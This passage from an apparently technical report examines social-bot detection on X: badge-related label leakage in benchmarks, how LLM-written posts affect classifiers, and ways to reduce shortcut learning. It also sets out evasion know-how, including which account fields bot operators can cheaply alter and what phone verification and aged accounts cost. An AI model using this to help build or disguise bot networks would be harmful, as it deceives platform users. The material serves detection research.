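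A fee is less of an obstacle to accounts that earn money from looking trustworthy. Xiao and colleagues found that subscribers were significantly more likely than legacy or randomly chosen accounts to promote a particular cryptocurrency or NFT (a tradable digital token). They suggest that promoters buy the badge to look legitimate. Some of these accounts may be people working by hand, so the finding does not show that subscribers are more often bots. But it is plausible that having the badge now makes an account less likely to be one type of bot and more likely to be another. If, say, 6% of bots and 2% of humans had one, the ratio would be 3, and the account at 10:1 odds would rise to a 97% probability of being a bot.

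### The one-question rule after the change

Labeling every unverified account a bot gave 82% accuracy on TwiBot-20. The table below applies this rule to the same mix of 55 bots and 45 humans, with different shares of verified accounts. The first row comes from data, and the other three are assumptions.

| Bots verified | Humans verified | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (TwiBot-20) | 60% (TwiBot-20) | 82% | 0.86 | 80% |
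| 5% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 54.5% | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 58.4% | 0.72 | 54% |
| 10% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 50.4% | 0.67 | 46% |

In the second row, the rule flags 52.25 of the 55 bots and correctly passes 2.25 of the 45 humans, so it classifies 54.5 of the 100 accounts correctly, compared with 55 if it flagged every account. F1 falls much less than accuracy, from 0.86 to 0.70, so a developer who monitored only F1 could miss that the rule no longer separates bots from humans.

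The choice of 5% hardly matters. If the same share r of bots and humans is verified, the accuracy is 0.55 − 0.10r, which is between 45% and 55% for any r. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, about 0.8% of accounts had the paid badge in January 2023. If that share applied to bots and humans alike, the accuracy would be 54.9%.

Published detectors use more than the badge, so they would lose less than this rule. The size of the loss depends on the model, and a flip test can estimate it in advance. The loss could be large on TwiBot-20 because many models do little better there than the badge alone.

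### From the paid badge to reach and follower counts

Leaving the badge out of a classifier's input does not fully protect the classifier from the change, because a paid badge can affect other fields, mainly by making an account's posts more visible. An account whose posts reach more people is likely to gain followers faster, and follower counts are among the most common inputs in bot detection.

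Bekavac and Mayer (2026) looked for this link in the source code that X has published for its recommendation system. They started at the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components that produced it. At each step they checked whether the running system could still call the code, because the published files include old, unused parts.

The first release of the code, from 2023, explicitly multiplied the ranking scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. It also exempted their posts from the usual rule that a post could reach a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked it or followed its author.

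By the 2025 release, X had removed the multipliers, and the rule that let these posts reach strangers was in older code that was no longer in use. But the badge is still an input to the model that ranks posts, with a weight that X has not published. A service that supplies push notifications still puts posts by paying authors first by default. X also computes a reputation score for each account, which starts highest for verified accounts and is another input to the ranking model.

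Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they read code and did not observe the live system, so they cannot tell which settings X uses or how many more people see a paying author's posts. Even the multiplier of 4 would not have quadrupled a post's audience, since the post also has to compete with others for a place in the timeline. They did not analyse the rewritten version of the system that X published in January 2026.

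X's own help page supports the link, however. It lists priority for replies as a subscriber benefit that increases with the price of the subscription. So payment still buys some visibility, whatever weight the ranking model gives the badge.

The account dana_48201973 is 40 days old and has 12 followers, a gain of 0.3 a day. If we assume that a paid badge had tripled that rate from the start, the account would have 36 followers and would pass the old rule that treats accounts with fewer than 30 as fake. Its follower-to-following ratio would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 and its daily gain from 0.3 to 0.9. With one purchase, the operator would have changed three classifier inputs besides the badge itself.

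Having more followers can also lead to a badge. Since April 2024, accounts with enough paying followers have received one automatically for free. This restores part of the old correlation between the badge and popularity, but without any identity check. Neither the audit nor the policy record shows how strong these effects are. Testing them would require follower counts over time for similar accounts with and without a badge.

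### Missing fields and deleted accounts

Platforms can also stop publishing a field, and the effect then depends on what the developer's program records in its place. If a platform hid the number of posts an account had liked, a program that turned missing values into zeros would record every account as having liked nothing. In the metadata model of Yang and colleagues, a high number of likes counts towards "human", so bot scores for ordinary users would tend to rise.

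Leaving the value blank avoids the false zero, but a decision tree that had complete records in training has no branch for a blank. The developer has to choose a substitute, such as the average, so the model treats very active people and silent accounts alike on that field.

A platform can also merge two groups under one value without removing a field. In Twitter's new badge field, "none" covered both unverified people and the politicians, reporters and celebrities who still had their legacy badges. The program would have run without an error message.

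Purges, in which a platform deletes many fake or inactive accounts at once, change the counts of the accounts that remain. Suppose a person has 34 followers, six of them spam accounts. If the platform deletes the six, the person has 28 followers, which is below the threshold of 30, and their daily follower growth falls too. If the purge also deletes accounts the person follows, their follower-to-following ratio can improve.

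Deletions also make it difficult to update an old dataset. Researchers who look up its accounts again get records only for accounts that still exist, which excludes the bots the platform caught. The remaining bots may be the ones with the most human-looking profiles, or those that nobody reported.

### Fewer data to measure the change

Retraining on new accounts would correct the weight a classifier gives the badge, but it needs recent records with reliable labels. Twitter's academic API, which Xiao and colleagues used for their study, closed on 29 April 2023, nine days after the company removed the legacy badges and the badge took on its new meaning for everyone.

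According to the European Commission's preliminary findings, X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by scraping. Its procedure for granting API access appeared to discourage research projects or leave disproportionately high fees as the only option. The final decision also criticises X for reading the eligibility rules too narrowly and granting too little data for too short a time. X replied that it had reasonably balanced access against its own interests and had good reasons not to allow indiscriminate scraping. Bellissens notes that the decision gave the company 90 working days to correct the problem.

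The number of accounts matters because badges are now rare among ordinary users. Suppose a research team labels 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, and ten accounts in each group have a badge. The estimated ratio is 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the team could not tell whether a badge more than halves or more than doubles the odds that an account is a bot. With 50 badges in each group, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.5. The estimate would hold only until X changed its rules again.

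The people who label the accounts may also still rely on the old meaning. In January 2023, Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults, and 52% believed that Twitter confirmed the identity of accounts with a blue badge. Powers and colleagues later surveyed 1,600 people and found that most knew about the paid system, but many still thought it included an identity check. An annotator who believes this is more likely to label a subscriber's account human. The new training data would again link the badge to the "human" label, even if bots and people bought it equally often.

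## Account metadata against posts written by language models

Paid verification made one metadata field cheap to acquire, and language models have made convincing posts even cheaper. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023), Ferrara warned that detectors relying on linguistic patterns might struggle to tell text generated by language models from human writing. Expert annotators had already found it hard to recognise text from GPT-2, a much weaker model.

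An account's history is harder to fake than its posts, because accounts take time to age, and followers and list memberships take time or money to accumulate. This is the main argument for keeping metadata in bot detectors, even though many metadata fields act as shortcuts in the benchmark datasets.

### What an operator can change

Katyal argues from a threat model, a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The bot operator has GPT-4 or a similar model and can fill in the profile however they like when opening an account. They cannot edit the platform's record of when the account was created, what it has posted, whom it has followed or how many lists other users have put it on. Katyal concludes that a detector should give most weight to the features that are hard to change.

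For example, if a language model rewrote all 2,000 of dana_48201973's posts, none of the 13 numbers in the account's feature vector would change.

The threat model leaves out sleeper bots, which build up years of ordinary-looking activity before their operators use them, and stolen accounts, which come with a real person's history. Katyal accepts that sleeper bots would defeat features based on account age.

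Operators can also change many metadata fields as easily as posts. Of Katyal's 24 metadata features, 13 describe the account's names or how complete its profile is, and the operator chooses all of these freely except the badge. The forest lost little accuracy without either the name features or the profile features, so this matters less than one might expect from how many there are.

The counts of posts, likes and accounts followed are a bigger weakness, because a bot can raise them by posting, liking and following. In Katyal's larger model, these counts, their daily rates and the ratio of posts to likes make up about 39% of the total impurity importance, compared with 14% for account age. Impurity importance is a rough measure, and the daily rates also depend on age. But the bots in that corpus followed far fewer accounts than the humans did, and an operator could easily remove that difference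 by having the bots follow more accounts.

### Two tests of rewritten posts

Katyal tested the argument by making the bots' text look more human and then scoring the accounts with classifiers trained on the original text. The test used 416 human accounts and 314 bot accounts. The content classifier was a random forest that used 12 features of the biography and one post, such as their length and number of links.

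In the rewriting test, a program edited the bots' posts to match the surface statistics of human posts. It capped the numbers of links, hashtags and mentions at values drawn from the human distribution, removed long runs of capital letters and shortened strings of exclamation or question marks. In the replacement test, Katyal directly overwrote the bots' content features with values drawn from human accounts in the training data. The table gives the AUC when the change was applied to every bot.

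| Classifier | Original posts | Posts rewritten | Content features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Metadata only | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Katyal treats the two results for the content classifier as lower and upper bounds on the damage a real language model could do. The rewriting test is mild, since it left the biography, the vocabulary and the subject of the post unchanged. The replacement test is as severe as possible, because a classifier cannot separate bots from humans using features that follow the same distribution in both groups. The result of 0.466 is consistent with guessing, since the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.02 with this many accounts, although Katyal describes it as well below chance.

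These limits apply only to the 12 surface features. A detector that analyses what an account promotes, or its whole posting history, might be less affected. Language models may also leave traces that neither test simulates.

The metadata classifier scored 0.981 every time because none of its features depends on the text and Katyal never altered the metadata, so its input stayed the same. The constant score is therefore not a finding about bots. If Katyal had instead replaced the bots' metadata with values from human accounts and left the text alone, the metadata classifier would have fallen to about 0.5 and the content classifier would have stayed at 0.842.

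The accounts also date from 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, and neither test involved a language model. Katyal acknowledges this and says that no public dataset of confirmed, manually labelled bots driven by language models existed. That overlooks Fox-2023, which has been public since 2023, although its makers could not be sure that ChatGPT wrote everything the bots posted.

### The price of each field

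The tests therefore leave the case for metadata resting on costs. Researchers have measured some of these in the markets where operators buy accounts.

A new account usually needs a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Vendors sell this verification, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports an average price of $0.10 per account on X in the year to July 2025. The figure comes from an index that tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

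Older accounts cost more. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 advertisements from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price for an X account was $17, and the median follower count in advertisements that gave one was 3,077. These are separate medians, and only 40% of advertisements gave a follower count, so a $17 account does not necessarily have 3,000 followers.

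| Field | How it can change | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Text of posts | At will | Almost nothing |
| Names, biography, picture, location | At will | Almost nothing |
| Posts, likes, accounts followed | Through the account's own activity; haste shows in the daily rates | Almost nothing |
| Followers | Other accounts must follow it | Vendors sell them in bulk |
| List memberships | Other accounts must add it | Probably similar to followers |
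| Creation date | Never, for a given account | Years of waiting, or the price of an older account |
| Paid badge on X | By subscription, with conditions | $8 a month |

Phone verification for 1,000 accounts would cost about $100, while buying 1,000 accounts at the median asking price would cost about $17,000. Like the price of the paid badge, the larger sum is less of an obstacle to scammers than to operators who only inflate follower counts.

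Very old accounts are probably scarcer than these prices suggest. Across five platforms, more than 70% of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues could trace to a profile were less than about three and a half years old. They do not report how price varies with age, but sellers clearly value it, since advertisements on underground markets specify whether an account is "aged" and whether its followers are real people or bots.

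Fake followers have long been for sale, and the University of Cambridge reports that large vendors still take bulk orders for them. It gives no price for followers, but an earlier study found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. If followers are similarly cheap, follower count offers much weaker protection than account age.

A sudden change in behaviour may still reveal that an account was bought. Katyal gives the example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. A detector would need the account's history to notice this, because a single metadata record, which is all Katyal's model uses, would combine the two periods.

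### A botnet that wrote with ChatGPT

Fox-2023 shows what the metadata of one such botnet looked like. Yang and Menczer found the botnet by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT uses when it refuses a request, as they describe in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. The search returned 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

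Some of the other accounts repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious news websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and concluded that they belonged to one botnet, which mainly promoted cryptocurrency. The human accounts in Fox-2023 came from four older datasets, 285 from each.

Most of the bot accounts were more than seven years old, older than the average human account in Katyal's corpus. If a classifier had learned from that corpus to associate older accounts with humans, the age of the Fox bots would probably have made it more likely to label them human. It is not known how the operator obtained such old accounts, but buying or hijacking them would explain it.

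On average, the bots had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted 150 times. An account with exactly these figures would pass the old rules for spotting fakes, which check followers, posts and follower-to-following ratio. About 14 of the average bot's followers, nearly a fifth, were other accounts in the botnet.

Botometer missed almost all of these bots. Detectors of machine-written text were also unreliable. GPTZero, a commercial tool, scored the bots' posts near zero, classing them as human writing.

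A tool from OpenAI did better at first. Averaging its scores over each account's posts separated the bots from the humans in Fox-2023 with an F1 of 0.84. But when Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 of them. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short messages, and a post as short as "thank you" could score above the threshold. Like many metadata classifiers, the text detector worked on the dataset used to tune it but misjudged ordinary users.

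### Old classifiers on new bots

In *MGDIL*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 13 combined datasets from 2015 to 2019, with about 29,500 humans and the same number of bots, then tested them on Fox-2023 and TwiBot-20. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing accounts that also appeared in the training data left 1,140 bots and 285 humans in Fox-2023. With that mix, labelling accounts by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 45.

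The table shows the existing methods that Qiao and colleagues used as baselines. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers, and a support vector machine separates two groups by the widest possible gap. RoBERTa is a language model that converts text into numbers for a classifier. Qwen is a larger language model, which they fine-tuned on account records written out as text.

| Baseline | Input | Fox-2023 | TwiBot-20 |
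|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Metadata | 23 | 60 |
| AdaBoost | Metadata | 27 | 68 |
| Support vector machine | Metadata | 31 | 57 |
| Decision tree | Metadata | 36 | 48 |
| Neural network | Metadata | 52 | 70 |
| Neural network with RoBERTa | Metadata and posts | 53 | 61 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Metadata | 35 | 74 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Metadata and a summary of posts | 70 | 73 |

The four standard metadata classifiers did worse than random guessing on Fox-2023. The random forest had an accuracy of 25% and a macro-F1 of 23, which is consistent with catching about 7% of the bots and correctly labeling about 96% of the humans. The scores are also consistent with misclassifying about three-quarters of both groups, but the first explanation is more likely because Botometer missed nearly all of these bots.

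Adding posts helped, but how much is uncertain. The network with RoBERTa had an accuracy of 82% on Fox-2023, where calling every account a bot would score 80%. Its macro-F1 of 53 was barely higher than that of the network using metadata alone. The comparison is also uneven, because Qiao and colleagues trained the RoBERTa version only on the two training datasets that contained posts.

The two versions of Qwen give a fairer comparison. Adding a summary of each account's posts doubled the macro-F1 on Fox-2023 from 35 to 70, but made no real difference on TwiBot-20. Both Fox-2023 scores had standard deviations of about 16 or 17 points across five training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Metadata can still be useful for detecting these bots, since a version of Qiao and colleagues' own method reached 87 with metadata alone.

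### How both results can be true

Katyal changed the accounts' text and kept their metadata fixed, while Qiao and colleagues applied their classifiers to new accounts whose metadata differed from that of the bots in the training data. Rewriting posts with a language model cannot change a metadata field such as account age, but the field can still mislead a classifier trained on earlier bots if later operators use accounts of a different age.

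Posts may have been more informative in Fox-2023 because of how Yang and Menczer found the bots. They searched for a phrase that identified text as ChatGPT's, then selected accounts by the websites the accounts linked to. This is close to label leakage, this time through posts. The bots' recent posts included 1,205 that showed they were written by a language model, about one per account on average. A more careful operator would have filtered these out, and the botnet might never have entered the dataset.

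The classifiers in the table did not train on Fox-2023, so they could not have learned its three websites, but they could still have recognised the kind of content the bots posted. Qiao and colleagues summarised each account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose, and found the Fox bots more aggressive and emotional than those in earlier datasets. An account that exists to advertise cryptocurrency must still do so when a language model makes its posts fluent. Katyal's tests treat text as a set of surface statistics, so they do not measure this kind of evidence.

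Metadata works very well when a model is trained on part of Fox-2023 and tested on the rest. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a detector that combines profile data, posting patterns and scores from two detectors of machine-written text. Profile data alone gave an F1 of 0.985, the same as the full model, while the machine-text scores alone gave 0.835. The Qwen results would suggest the opposite order, but this model could learn what these particular bots' profiles looked like.

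That score is weak evidence that metadata can identify bots driven by language models in general. All the bots came from one botnet, and the profile data included their biographies, which commonly mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchains and which an operator could easily rewrite. The human accounts came from datasets of posts that researchers had collected years earlier. If their profile records are equally old, any field that Twitter changed in the meantime could separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with automation.

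## Choosing training accounts, labels and features to reduce the dependence

A developer can prevent some shortcuts before training starts by choosing which accounts to collect, how to label them and which fields to give the model. Other measures work only after the detector is in use. Each measure has a drawback, usually the need for more labelled accounts or more access to data, or lower accuracy on old benchmarks.

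### Labels from evidence outside the model's input

A metadata classifier needs labels that come from something other than metadata. Elmas and colleagues used purchased retweets to label bots, but humans are harder to label this way. Hays and colleagues describe one group of humans in Cresci-2015 who followed a research account called @TheFakeProject and completed a CAPTCHA, a test that people pass more easily than software. The CAPTCHA result does not appear in any profile field, so it cannot leak into the classifier's input. But people who volunteer for a research project may differ from other users, so the sample may not be representative even if the labels are sound.

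Developers can keep human labellers from seeing the fields that the model will use. According to Yang and colleagues, four undergraduates labelled the accounts in Gilani-2017 from a table of key information. If that table included follower counts, the labels partly reflect the students' beliefs about them, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn the students' rule of thumb.

Annotators who see only posts and posting times can't pass on such beliefs, but they have less information, and people already recognise newer bots poorly. They may also introduce a different bias, as Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to judge accounts to be bots when they disagree with the opinions those accounts express.

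Developers should publish their labelling rules, because outsiders need them to find flaws in the training data. Botometer's developers reported that they labelled 505 accounts as political bots because the accounts were hyperactive and took part in "follow trains" or systematically deleted their posts. Gallwitz and Kreil object that human activists also use follow trains to gain followers quickly. The rule also causes leakage, because joining a follow train raises an account's follower and following counts, and Botometer uses such counts as input.

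Feng and colleagues likewise published the rule that labeled every verified account in TwiBot-20 as human, which allowed Hays and colleagues to explain why the verified badge predicted the labels so well. With the rule published, later users know which field to distrust, although the leak remains. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several independent annotators follow a shared public rubric. They also recommend replacing the yes/no label with a score for the degree of automation, which would suit cyborgs better.

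The record should also include the date of each label. When Botometer's developers tested a new version, they found 332 accounts labeled human that the old version scored as human and the new one as bots. Three-quarters came from Caverlee-2011. The developers inspected 50 of the 332 and found that most of the labels were no longer accurate, because the accounts had been inactive for years, had turned to spam or were under the control of third-party apps.

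### Dropping, coarsening or dating a field

Botometer's developers left the verified badge out of its features because using it could cause the tool to miss bots, as they explain in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*. They contrast Botometer with tweetbotornot2, another public detector, which uses the badge and tends to give verified accounts low bot scores, including automated ones such as @twittersupport.

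Dropping the verified badge may lower a classifier's accuracy on an old benchmark where most of the human accounts are verified, but that is not a good reason to put the badge back. In two test sets that the developers used to compare the tools, 98% and 72% of the human accounts were verified, which gave tweetbotornot2 an advantage it would not have on ordinary users.

Dropping a feature achieves less when the remaining features can predict it. Paul and colleagues had predicted legacy verification from other features with an accuracy of 98.9%. O'Grady (2020), in *Times Change and Your Training Data Should Too*, used only eight account features, such as account age and follower count, to predict whether a tweet came from a verified account. Seven kinds of classifier achieved an average Matthews correlation of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That figure may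 be too high because all the tweets came from 1,633 users and O'Grady split the data by tweet, so the same account could appear in both training and test data.

Coarsening a field means replacing exact values with broad ones. For example, a developer might group follower counts into bands of 0–9, 10–99, 100–999 and so on. If a paid badge tripled dana_48201973's followers from 12 to 36, the account would cross the old threshold of 30 but stay in the same band. Coarsening loses detail, and the bands still separate celebrities from everyone else.

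Dating a field means recording what its value meant at the time. For Twitter's blue badge, the dates of the policy changes suggest this coding:

| Date of the account record | Meaning of a blue badge | Value to store |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 November 2022 | Legacy verification | "Legacy" |
| From then until the new API field in December | Legacy or paid | "Unknown" |
| From the new field until 20 April 2023 | Legacy or paid, which the two API fields together can separate | "Legacy" or "paid" |
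| After 20 April 2023 | Subscription, or a free badge for an account with many paying followers | "Paid" |

This coding prevents a model from treating a subscriber as a notable person, but it does not teach the model anything about subscribers. The "paid" value never occurs in data from before November 2022, so a decision tree cannot split on it and sends subscribers down the same branch as accounts without a badge. In TwiBot-20, 75% of the accounts in that branch are bots. The model can separate subscribers from accounts without a badge only after the developer adds recent labelled accounts that include subscribers.

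### Reweighting and the empty cell

Instead of removing the badge, a developer can try to break its link with the label by giving some training accounts more weight than others. The weight for each combination of label and badge is:

weight = P(label) × P(badge) / P(label, badge)

Each training account's weight is how common its combination of label and verification badge would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common the combination actually is. Combinations that are rarer than they would be by chance get a weight above 1. After weighting, the share of bots should be the same among verified and unverified accounts, so the model can't learn anything from the badge alone.

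The table applies the formula to 100 accounts with TwiBot-20's proportions and to an invented variant in which five of the 55 bots have a badge.

| | Verified bots | Unverified bots | Verified humans | Unverified humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20, accounts | 0 | 55 | 27 | 18 |
| TwiBot-20, weight | undefined | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1.83 |
| Invented variant, accounts | 5 | 50 | 27 | 18 |
| Invented variant, weight | 3.52 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.70 |

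In the variant, the weights give bots the same share of the total weight in both groups, 55%. The verified group has a total weight of 32, of which 17.6 belongs to bots, and the unverified group has a total weight of 68, of which 37.4 belongs to bots.

In TwiBot-20, the formula divides by zero for verified bots because the dataset contains none, and no weight can make up for the missing accounts. If the developer applies the other three weights anyway, all the verified accounts are still human. Labelling verified accounts human and unverified accounts bots is then correct for 52.3 of the 85.15 points of weight, or 61%, compared with 53% for labelling everyone human. The badge is less useful to the model than before, but still helps it separate bots from humans.

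Even when the cell is not empty, a few accounts may receive much of the weight. In Katyal's corpus, about 1% of the bots, or roughly ten accounts, are verified. Each would count about 27 times, so a flexible model could memorise those ten instead of learning what verified bots have in common.

The most direct way to fill an empty cell is to collect the missing accounts, such as verified news outlets that use software to post their headlines. But TwiBot-20's bot label was meant to cover only malicious bots, so adding these accounts as bots would change what the label means.

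A developer could also remove every verified account from the training data. For TwiBot-20 this would leave 6,589 bots and about 2,100 humans. The model could then not learn to rely on the badge, and the remaining humans would look more like ordinary users. But the model would have no examples of famous people and might flag them for their unusual profiles.

### Randomising the badge in training copies

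Developers can also fill the empty cell with synthetic accounts. They copy the training accounts and give some of the copies a badge at random, regardless of label. The training data then include bots with badges, which the original data lack.

Suppose the developer randomises the badge in half of the training examples, giving it to 27% of that half, the same share as in TwiBot-20 as a whole. The share of bots with a badge rises from zero to 13.5%, and the share of humans with one falls from 60% to 43.5%. A badge then multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 0.31, whereas in the original data it rules out a bot. An account whose other evidence gives 10:1 odds of being a bot would therefore still have a 76% probability of being one.

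If the developer randomises the badge in every example, the ratio is 1 and the field no longer helps the model classify accounts, so the result is close to dropping it. If the developer randomises the badge in only some examples, the model can still use it but also has to learn from other fields. This should reduce gradient starvation, because a verified person whose copy has lost the badge is no longer easy to classify.

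Masking is a variant in which the developer replaces the badge with "unknown" in only some of the copies. Its main benefit is that if a platform changes what the badge means, the developer can set the badge to "unknown" for every account, and the model will already have learned to classify accounts without it. A model trained without masking would have to be retrained, or would treat the missing value as "no badge". But masking does not weaken the effect of a badge the model does receive, because all the unmasked verified accounts are still human.

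Both methods create odd accounts, such as a verified one with three followers, and neither deals with proxies for the badge. A celebrity whose badge is hidden still has a celebrity's follower count and list memberships. The developer could mask those fields along with the badge, but that would weaken any real evidence they hold.

Changing the badge in only part of the data is not enough either. Yang and colleagues set it to "false" in verified-2019, which they used for testing, but the celebrities in their training data seem to have kept their badges. SHAP analysis showed that the trained model still treated a badge as a sign of a human.

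### Selecting training datasets by results on unseen ones

In the same 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues made the best-known attempt at selecting the training data. They used a simple model, a random forest of 100 trees with 20 metadata features, and varied only the training datasets.

Eight of the features came directly from the account record: five counts (posts, followers, accounts followed, likes and list memberships), the verified badge and two settings for the profile's appearance. The other twelve were calculated, including a daily or hourly rate for each count, the follower-to-following ratio, and the lengths of the names and biography. Another calculated feature estimated how likely a screen name was to be a random string, by averaging how often each pair of adjacent characters in it occurred in two million real screen names.

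They had eight candidate training datasets, which allow 255 combinations. Eight of these contain only bots or only humans, so they trained 247 models. They then ranked the models on six tests:

- AUC on each of four datasets that no candidate had trained on
- AUC in cross-validation on the model's own training data
- agreement with Botometer's scores on 100,000 random, unlabelled accounts

They multiplied each model's six ranks and chose the model with the smallest product, M196. It was trained on five of the eight datasets, about 18,500 accounts in all. The table compares it with M246, which was trained on all eight, about 67,800 accounts, and with Botometer, which was trained on the same eight but uses more than 1,000 features.

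| Test | Botometer | M196 (five datasets) | M246 (all eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Gilani-2017 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with Botometer | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Trained on about a quarter of the accounts, M196 beat M246 on five tests and tied on the sixth. This is good evidence that adding a dataset can make a detector worse when the dataset's patterns contradict those in the others. But the gains were large only on the two easy datasets. All three detectors did poorly on Gilani-2017 and Rtbust-2019, where students or researchers had labelled accounts by hand.

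The method uses the four unseen datasets to help choose the winner from 247 candidates, so the winner's scores on them are likely to be higher than its scores on a fifth dataset would be. A developer who copies the method should keep one more dataset out of the selection. Multiplying ranks also lets a model win despite a poor result on one test. A model that comes first on five tests and hundredth on the sixth has a product of 100, which beats the product of 729 for a model that comes third on all six. Rewarding agreement with Botometer also favours models that share its errors, such as its tendency to flag inactive accounts.

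*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) describes how the idea was used in BotometerLite, a lighter version of Botometer whose developers also selected its training datasets. Other researchers have tried to make training on many datasets together succeed. In *BotArtist*, Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2023) trained a profile-only model on nine datasets at once and compared it with earlier detectors, including the random forest of Yang and colleagues.

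When Shevtsov and colleagues trained that random forest on each dataset separately, its F1 was 85 out of 100 on TwiBot-20 and 72 on Gilani-2017. When they trained it on all nine datasets together, its F1 fell to 15 and 4. TwiBot-22 supplies about 91% of the labelled accounts in the mixture, and 86% of its accounts are human, so the forest probably learned to give nearly every account a low bot score. BotArtist, which gives extra weight to the rarer class and chooses its threshold from the data, kept an F1 of 80 on TwiBot-20.

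BotArtist's average over the nine datasets still fell from 83 to 68.5 when it was trained on all of them together. Its 49 candidate features include the badge and account age, so some of its score on TwiBot-20 may come from leakage. The experiment also used every dataset in training, so it did not test the model on an unfamiliar one. In 2026, *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* still treats performance on unfamiliar datasets as the central problem.

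### A separate classifier for each type of bot

Botometer's developers took a different approach in its fourth version, released in 2020. They had found that the most useful features varied with the type of bot. Among the bots in Cresci-2017, older spam bots stood out for their use of adjectives, newer ones for the sentiment of their posts, and fake followers for how many accounts they followed for each follower. Training a single classifier on all types tends to favor features that suit the largest group.

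They therefore trained one random forest for each type, using all the bots of that type and an equal number of humans from all the datasets. They kept the old general classifier to recognise humans. A new account gets a score from each forest, and the most confident forest determines the result.

Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.3, which counts as 0.7 for "human", while the fake-follower forest gives 0.2 and the spam forest 0.8. The spam forest's 0.8 is the highest value, so the account gets a score of 0.8. If the spam forest had given 0.6, the general forest's 0.7 would have been the highest, and the account would have gotten a score of 0.3.

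On six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%, which raised F1 from 47% to 73%. These averages slightly overstate the method's performance, since two of the six sets contained bots that were also in the training data. When the developers combined the test sets and removed duplicates, F1 rose only from 73% to 77%. The developers warn that such comparisons depend heavily on which datasets researchers choose.

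The design is also easier to update, because a developer can add a new type of bot by training one more forest and leaving the others unchanged. In a test on a held-out dataset, the developers added labelled accounts 50 at a time, up to 800. The new design learned faster than a single classifier, in which more than 67,000 old accounts diluted the new ones' influence on the splits.

Training a separate classifier for each bot type does not remove shortcuts, however. Hays and colleagues found that a decision tree applying at most four tests to each account separated fake followers from humans with 94% accuracy and spammers from humans with 89%. Datasets of the same type were also easy to tell apart. A forest trained on spammers may therefore learn the quirks of a few spam datasets, and because the final label comes from the most confident forest, one such forest can be enough to label a person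 a bot.

### Evidence about groups of accounts

The methods above all classify accounts one at a time. Cresci surveyed more than 230 detectors and found that 2018 was the first year in which new detectors for groups outnumbered those for single accounts. Group detection is based on the idea that an operator who controls many accounts can make each profile look normal but finds it harder to make them behave independently, since they serve the same purpose.

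One such method writes each account's activity as a string of letters, for example T for a post, R for a retweet and A for a reply. It then looks for the longest sequence of letters that several accounts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The strings TRRATR and TRRATT share the five-letter sequence TRRAT. A person with the string ATTRAA shares a sequence of at most three letters with TRRATR. Over hundreds of actions, unrelated people rarely share long sequences, so the method labels accounts as bots when their shared sequence is unusually long. Other methods compare the times of posts or retweets, or search for groups of accounts that nearly all follow or retweet the same targets.

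Most group-based detectors need no labelled accounts, so they avoid label leakage from the verification badge. Metadata can also be more informative across a group than in a single profile. An account created in October 2013 is not suspicious for that reason alone, but it is suspicious when most accounts in a retweeting group were created within a few days of each other, as Elmas and colleagues found. Yang and Menczer likewise identified the Fox-2023 botnet by its shared links.

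Group methods miss bots that work alone, and Cresci notes that small, loosely coordinated groups may leave too little evidence. They can also flag people who act together, such as devoted fans or campaign volunteers. *Social Bots* also notes that coordinated accounts are not always automated, so a group detector may find a campaign without showing that software ran it. Comparing accounts also takes a lot of computation and data. A set of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs, and the developer needs each account's posting history, which platforms now rarely provide.

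Classifiers can also use links between accounts. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* classifies an account by small patterns of follow links around it, such as whether it follows a known bot that also follows a known human. The method uses no profile fields, but it needs labels for the neighbours. In TwiBot-20 those labels come partly from the badge, so the classifier could still depend on the badge indirectly.

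The paper also gives a formula for the best AUC that any one pattern can achieve:
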